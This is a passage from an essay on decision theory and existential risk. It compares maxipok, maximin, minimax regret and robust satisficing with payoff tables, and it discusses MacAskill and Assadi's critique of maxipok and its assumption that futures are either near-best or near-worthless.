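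Minimax regret and maxipok both select B, but for different reasons. C's largest regret is the 999 units it gives up in S2 by letting humanity die out. B's is the 600 units it gives up in S3 by leaving the suffering at its worst. Minimax regret selects the action with the smaller of these figures, so it ranks B and C as expected utility would if S2 and S3 were equally probable. If the payoffs in S3 were twice as bad, B's largest regret would be 1,200 and minimax regret would select C. Maxipok would still select B, because no action leads to an OK outcome in S3.

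An agent who knew that a future of suffering was ten times as likely as a preventable threat would have good reason to reject both rules and choose C. But that reason would come from expected utility, which requires some idea of the probabilities.

### Regret and the doom that nobody can prevent

Planners of energy networks and flood defences often use minimax regret, which some call "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that in ordinary worst-case planning, a single disaster that is bad under every option can determine the choice. This problem is very close to Bostrom's party example. Minimax regret avoids it because regret measures only how far an option falls short of the best option in the same scenario. In S1, the regrets of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1, too small to affect the result.

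Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 for the ordinary worst-case rule and 0.329 for minimax regret. The improvement is small, and random costs rarely produce a scenario like Bostrom's, where minimax regret has its main advantage.

A serious drawback of the rule is that adding an option can change the agent's choice even if the agent doesn't take the new option. Suppose the payoff of A and B in S3 is −1,200 rather than −1,000, and someone then discovers a certain and painless way of ending humanity (D), with a payoff of zero in every state.

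| Largest regret | A | B | C | D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is unavailable | 998 | 800 | 999 | – | B |
| D is available | 1,200 | 1,200 | 999 | 1,000 | C |

The agent doesn't choose D, but D would have been the best action in S3, so discovering it raises the regret of every other action there. As a result, the agent switches from preventing extinction to softening a future of suffering, although neither action has changed. Maximin and maxipok don't have this defect, because the score each gives an action doesn't depend on which other actions are available.

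Minimax regret lacks a property that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This also causes trouble in ordinary planning. Anderson and Zachary warn that when a planner chooses between projects from several firms, the firms may be able to game the process. They add that minimax regret replaces an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Maximin has this weakness too.

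### What maxipok leaves out

Under maxipok, as for Parfit, the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone matters enormously. But maxipok gives no weight in itself to the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, because both would count as OK outcomes if the survivors were certain to recover. In practice, such a war would probably make a permanent collapse more likely, and a follower of maxipok would oppose it for that reason. That is an odd reason to oppose the deaths of several billion people, and it shows why Bostrom had to allow for other moral ends.

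The rule is just as insensitive to differences between catastrophes. In the earlier variation called S2*, humanity dies out unless B saves it, but if B does save it, it goes on to a future worth −1000. Compare B with consuming now when both S2 and S2* are possible:

- Maximin rejects B, even if S2* has a probability of one in a billion.
- Maxipok selects B, even if S2* is a thousand times as probable as S2, because neither action leads to an OK outcome in S2*.
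- Expected utility favours B only if S2 is at least about as probable as S2*, leaving aside the single units of enjoyment.

Someone who thinks S2* is ten times as probable as S2 should be alarmed by what maxipok implies here. They might think that humanity would probably have a terrible future if it survived, yet following maxipok would mean protecting humanity for the smaller chance that things go well.

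However, maximin and maxipok are more alike than they look, since both are related to robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes this rule as an alternative to maximising utility. The agent first decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. The next table applies the rule to the original payoffs, with three standards for what counts as good enough.

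| "Good enough" means at least | States where A is good enough | States where B is good enough | States where C is good enough | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | S1, S2, S4 | S1, S2, S4 | all four | C |
| 2 | S1, S2, S4 | S2, S4 | S4 | A |
| 1000 | S4 | S2, S4 | S4 | B |

Robust satisficing gives the same answer as maxipok when the standard is 1000. Maximin corresponds to setting the standard at the highest level that some action can guarantee, which is −400 here. With a standard of 2, which a little fun before the end is enough to meet, robust satisficing selects Bostrom's party.

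In every row, the selected action is good enough in every state where any alternative is, and in at least one other state, so the choice doesn't depend on which states are more likely. Maximin and maxipok therefore disagree in this example about how good an outcome has to be. A follower of maximin requires only the best outcome they can guarantee, which may be very poor under existential risk, while a follower of maxipok seeks a good future and accepts that no action can guarantee one.

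### Two threats with overlapping ranges

Maxipok runs into difficulty when each action leads to an OK outcome in a state where the other doesn't. Suppose a generation faces two threats and can remove only one. Action B removes a threat whose probability is somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent, while action F removes one whose probability is somewhere between 3 and 5 per cent. For simplicity, assume that the two threats can't both occur and that nothing else endangers humanity. The probability of an OK outcome is then 100 per cent minus the probability of the threat that remains.

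| Action | Lowest probability of an OK outcome | Highest probability of an OK outcome | Smallest reduction in risk | Largest reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 95% | 97% | 1 point | 10 points |
| F | 90% | 99% | 3 points | 5 points |

B is better if the actual probabilities are 8 per cent for B's threat and 4 per cent for F's, but F is better if they are 2 and 4 per cent. An agent who doesn't know which probability is higher can't use the rule "Maximise the probability of an OK outcome" to choose between them.

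One way to choose is to maximise the lowest probability of an OK outcome. This favours B, whose lowest probability is 95 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the other option. The rule is equivalent to maxmin expected utility with a payoff of 1 for every OK outcome and 0 for every catastrophe. The agent is again reasoning from the worst case, as in maximin, but about probabilities rather than outcomes.

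A cautious agent might instead compare what each action is certain to achieve. F reduces the risk by at least 3 points and B by at least 1, so F comes first. This is also worst-case reasoning, but it gives the opposite answer. Not knowing how likely B's threat is gives the agent more reason to remove it if they judge by how safe humanity ends up, but less reason if they judge by how much their own action contributed. Humanity's final safety seems the better standard for someone who wants humanity to survive, while the guaranteed contribution matters more to a donor who wants to be sure of having made a difference.

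With these probabilities, minimax regret also favours B. An agent who chooses B could give up to 4 percentage points of safety, if the probability of B's threat is 1 per cent and that of F's is 5 per cent. An agent who chooses F could lose up to 7 points. So two of these three rules favour B, but an agent can't use maxipok to choose among the rules.

### Can an agent count the cases without probabilities?

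Robust satisficing seems to offer another way to choose between B and F. Suppose an action is good enough if it makes an OK outcome at least 96 per cent likely, which means that the threat it leaves behind has a probability of 4 per cent or less. This holds for half of B's range of 3 to 5 per cent and a third of F's range of 1 to 10 per cent, so B is good enough across a larger share of the possibilities.

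But the shares depend on how the agent measures the range. With small probabilities, people often think in ratios, so that the step from 1 to 2 per cent is as large as the step from 2 to 4. On that measure, F is good enough over about 60 per cent of its range and B over about 56 per cent, so F does better. Nothing in the example makes either measure more correct.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise this problem for robust satisficing in general. A measure of how many possibilities an option can handle closely resembles a probability measure, which an agent under deep uncertainty is supposed to lack. They suggest that the worry may be answerable, but it is awkward for anyone who adopts the approach to avoid probabilities.

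Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 1972 paper on planning in which Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta judged a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that could still be achieved after it. The three acknowledged that this amounts to giving every outcome the same probability, with a payoff of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Maxipok uses the same payoffs, so their criterion closely resembles maxipok for an agent who treats all outcomes as equally likely.

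Mogensen and Thorstad still see some appeal in robustness. A policy that looks best under someone's best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic under others that the evidence also allows. Maxmin expected utility guards against this, but they think it gives extreme estimates too much influence, which is the lone pessimist problem discussed earlier. If one expert in a hundred raised the upper limit for F's threat from 5 to 11 per cent, B's lowest probability of an OK outcome would fall to 89 per cent, and the agent would switch to F.

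They suggest that voting theory may help justify looking for what is good enough. In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If the hundred experts used approval voting to judge whether B and F were safe enough, one expert's change of mind could change each total by at most one vote. The agent would still have to decide which experts get a vote, which is much the same problem as deciding how to measure the range.

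### Robust decision-making in practice

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision-making around the turn of the millennium. The method uses computers to test strategies against a great many possible futures, rather than to make better predictions (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle in which analysts set out the decision, generate a large set of simulated cases, look for clusters of scenarios in which a policy does badly, and weigh the trade-offs. If they find a weakness, they can revise the policy and start again.

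Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this with a climate policy study by Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert modeled many different consumers and firms deciding how to use energy, and chose 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the range of plausible futures. They then looked for the policy with low regret across a smaller set of scenarios based on those combinations.

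The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies became more productive as their use grew or people could learn about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also calculated how probable these conditions and severe climate damage would have to be for the combination to be preferable, so their method can use probabilities without assuming they are known.

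C has higher expected utility than B once S3 is about 1.67 times as probable as S2. Calculating this threshold is a small example of the same approach. An agent may have no idea how likely either state is and still have an opinion on whether S3 is nearly twice as likely as S2. Two people who disagree about B and C can also see that their disagreement depends on this ratio.

But knowing what a choice depends on doesn't settle it. Lempert and his colleagues sometimes present the method as an aid to thinking about trade-offs rather than a way to find the best strategy. At other times they recommend strategies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Considering only plausible futures, like setting a plausibility threshold, would probably exclude Bostrom's vacuum decay before the analysis began.

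### Are all futures near-best or near-worthless?

In *Against Maxipok* (January 2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi raise another problem for maxipok that would remain even if everyone knew the probabilities. They argue that the rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Roughly, this says that every likely future is either very good or close to worthless, and that no action can lead to anything in between. If so, the only way to improve the long-term future is to make a very good future more likely.

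The main example is a world in which terrorists could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasted. Maxipok favours the world government, even though it would lower expected value from 0.99V to 0.95V, where V is the value of the future without it if humanity survives.

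The longer Forethought paper by the same two writers separates the effects. Write P for the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the agent does nothing useful, and K for the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, the gain in expected value is

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. For the world government, they are 0.01V and −0.05V. Maxipok depends only on P, so it leaves out the larger effect. The formula also gives every catastrophe a value of zero, so neither term includes the benefit of work like C, which makes a catastrophe less terrible.

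Maximin does no better than maxipok in this example. If bioterrorism is the only danger, the worst outcome is extinction without the government and 0.95V with it, so maximin also favours the government. Minimax regret does too, since the largest regret is 0.95V without the government and only 0.05V with it. Of the four rules, only expected utility rejects the government, and its verdict depends on trusting the 1 per cent estimate. If the risk could be anything up to 10 per cent, the lowest expected value without the government is 0.90V, so maxmin expected utility would also favour the government. The example is a clear objection to maxipok when people know the odds, but a weaker one under deep uncertainty.

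Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, so he would probably accept that something like Dichotomy matters. Without it, maxipok's recommendation depends heavily on which outcomes count as OK, and a small change in the definition of a "drastic" loss of potential can reverse it. Suppose humanity can choose between a future worth 600 for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 1000 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Maxipok favours the certain future, as maximin does, if 600 counts as OK, but it favours the gamble, as expected utility does, if 600 counts as a drastic loss of potential.

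### Three arguments for Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to accept Dichotomy. One is that any society good enough to survive might gradually discover what is valuable and end up close to the best possible future. They reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what was good and not care, or take steps to avoid finding out.

Another defence of maxipok is that value might have a fairly low ceiling, so that most decent futures come close to it. This fits the reluctance discussed earlier to risk a good future for a vastly bigger one. But Forethought points out that suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If the best future is hardly better than one happy solar system, while the worst fills every reachable system with torment,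 even a one in 10²² chance of the worst would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. This defence therefore tends to support hastening extinction, which maxipok aims to prevent.

One reader doubted that such a future was likely, arguing that beings who could end their own lives wouldn't go on living in misery in vast numbers. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone created deliberately to threaten altruists. The objection also doesn't cover beings who can't end their lives, and a future designed to be as bad as possible would presumably contain many of them.

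The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other. A civilisation would then either devote itself to that use or achieve comparatively little. MacAskill and Assadi find mixed evidence for this. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than the rest. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. Neither finding is much evidence about what minds in the distant future could experience, so MacAskill and Assadi are right to stay agnostic.

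They also raise two more general objections. First, different groups might divide up space and use their shares very differently, so the whole future could have 10, 40 or 80 per cent of the greatest possible value. Second, anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should give some probability to futures in between. A reader replied that if thousands of groups shared out space, the good and bad ones would average out. The total would then be hard to influence, and surviving until the division would matter most. This seems right for a very large number of independent groups, but less so if a few powers set the terms for everyone else.

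A defender of maxipok could drop Dichotomy and argue that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, because everything else washes out over time. But MacAskill and Assadi think the chance that some values, institutions or distributions of power will become effectively permanent this century is at least as high as the chance of extinction. Advanced AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, or the first groups to settle other star systems might hold them for good. The Forethought paper adds that if everything short of extinction did wash out, the right rule would be to maximise the probability that civilisation survives, which is narrower than maxipok.

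### Judging a rule of thumb

The most common complaint about this criticism is that it treats maxipok as a claim that could be true or false, whereas Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, and no rule of thumb is right every time. One reader argued that maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good guidance compared with other rules people might realistically follow. An example like the world government shows that maxipok can go wrong, but not that people who follow it usually do worse than people who follow other rules.

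The Forethought paper tests a much stronger principle than Bostrom's, and a person could use maxipok every day without believing it. Under this precise form of maxipok, any action that is near-best overall in the most important decisions must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

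The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy that might be enough for a rule of thumb: most permanent changes that lead away from the best futures leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. These changes would then count as existential catastrophes, and people following maxipok would try to prevent them. The world government, which reduces value by only 5 per cent, would be an unusual case. This view is reasonable, but it makes maxipok harder to apply because the agent has to work out which changes to laws and institutions would be that destructive.

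However, nobody can test a rule for humanity's long-term survival by its record. Mogensen and Thorstad make this point about robust satisficing. People have only recently begun to use such methods, and the intended results may be centuries away, so there is almost no evidence of how well they work. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing must rest mostly on intuitions about what a good choice looks like. The same must be true of maxipok. Defenders who want to judge it by how often it guides people well have to estimate that figure with the same uncertain probabilities that made a rule of thumb attractive.

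Ease of use is a better argument for it. MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on a broader class of "grand challenges", in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. To identify one, an agent has to estimate how good the future would be under different institutions and how likely humanity is to survive. That is more than maxipok requires, and much more than maximin does. Another reader pointed out that rival governments might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

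Even maxipok may require knowledge that people lack. In a comment under the newsletter version of MacAskill and Assadi's article, a reader objected that the rule assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Some people want to slow the development of AI, while others want to press on so that careful developers solve its safety problems before careless ones build something dangerous. The two sides could agree that they should maximise the probability of an OK outcome and still recommend opposite policies. For B and F, the agent at least knew that each action would reduce the risk. Here the agent doesn't know which policy would reduce it and which would increase it. If either could make a catastrophe more likely, choosing the one with the better worst case again depends on how pessimistic an estimate the agent is willing to consider.
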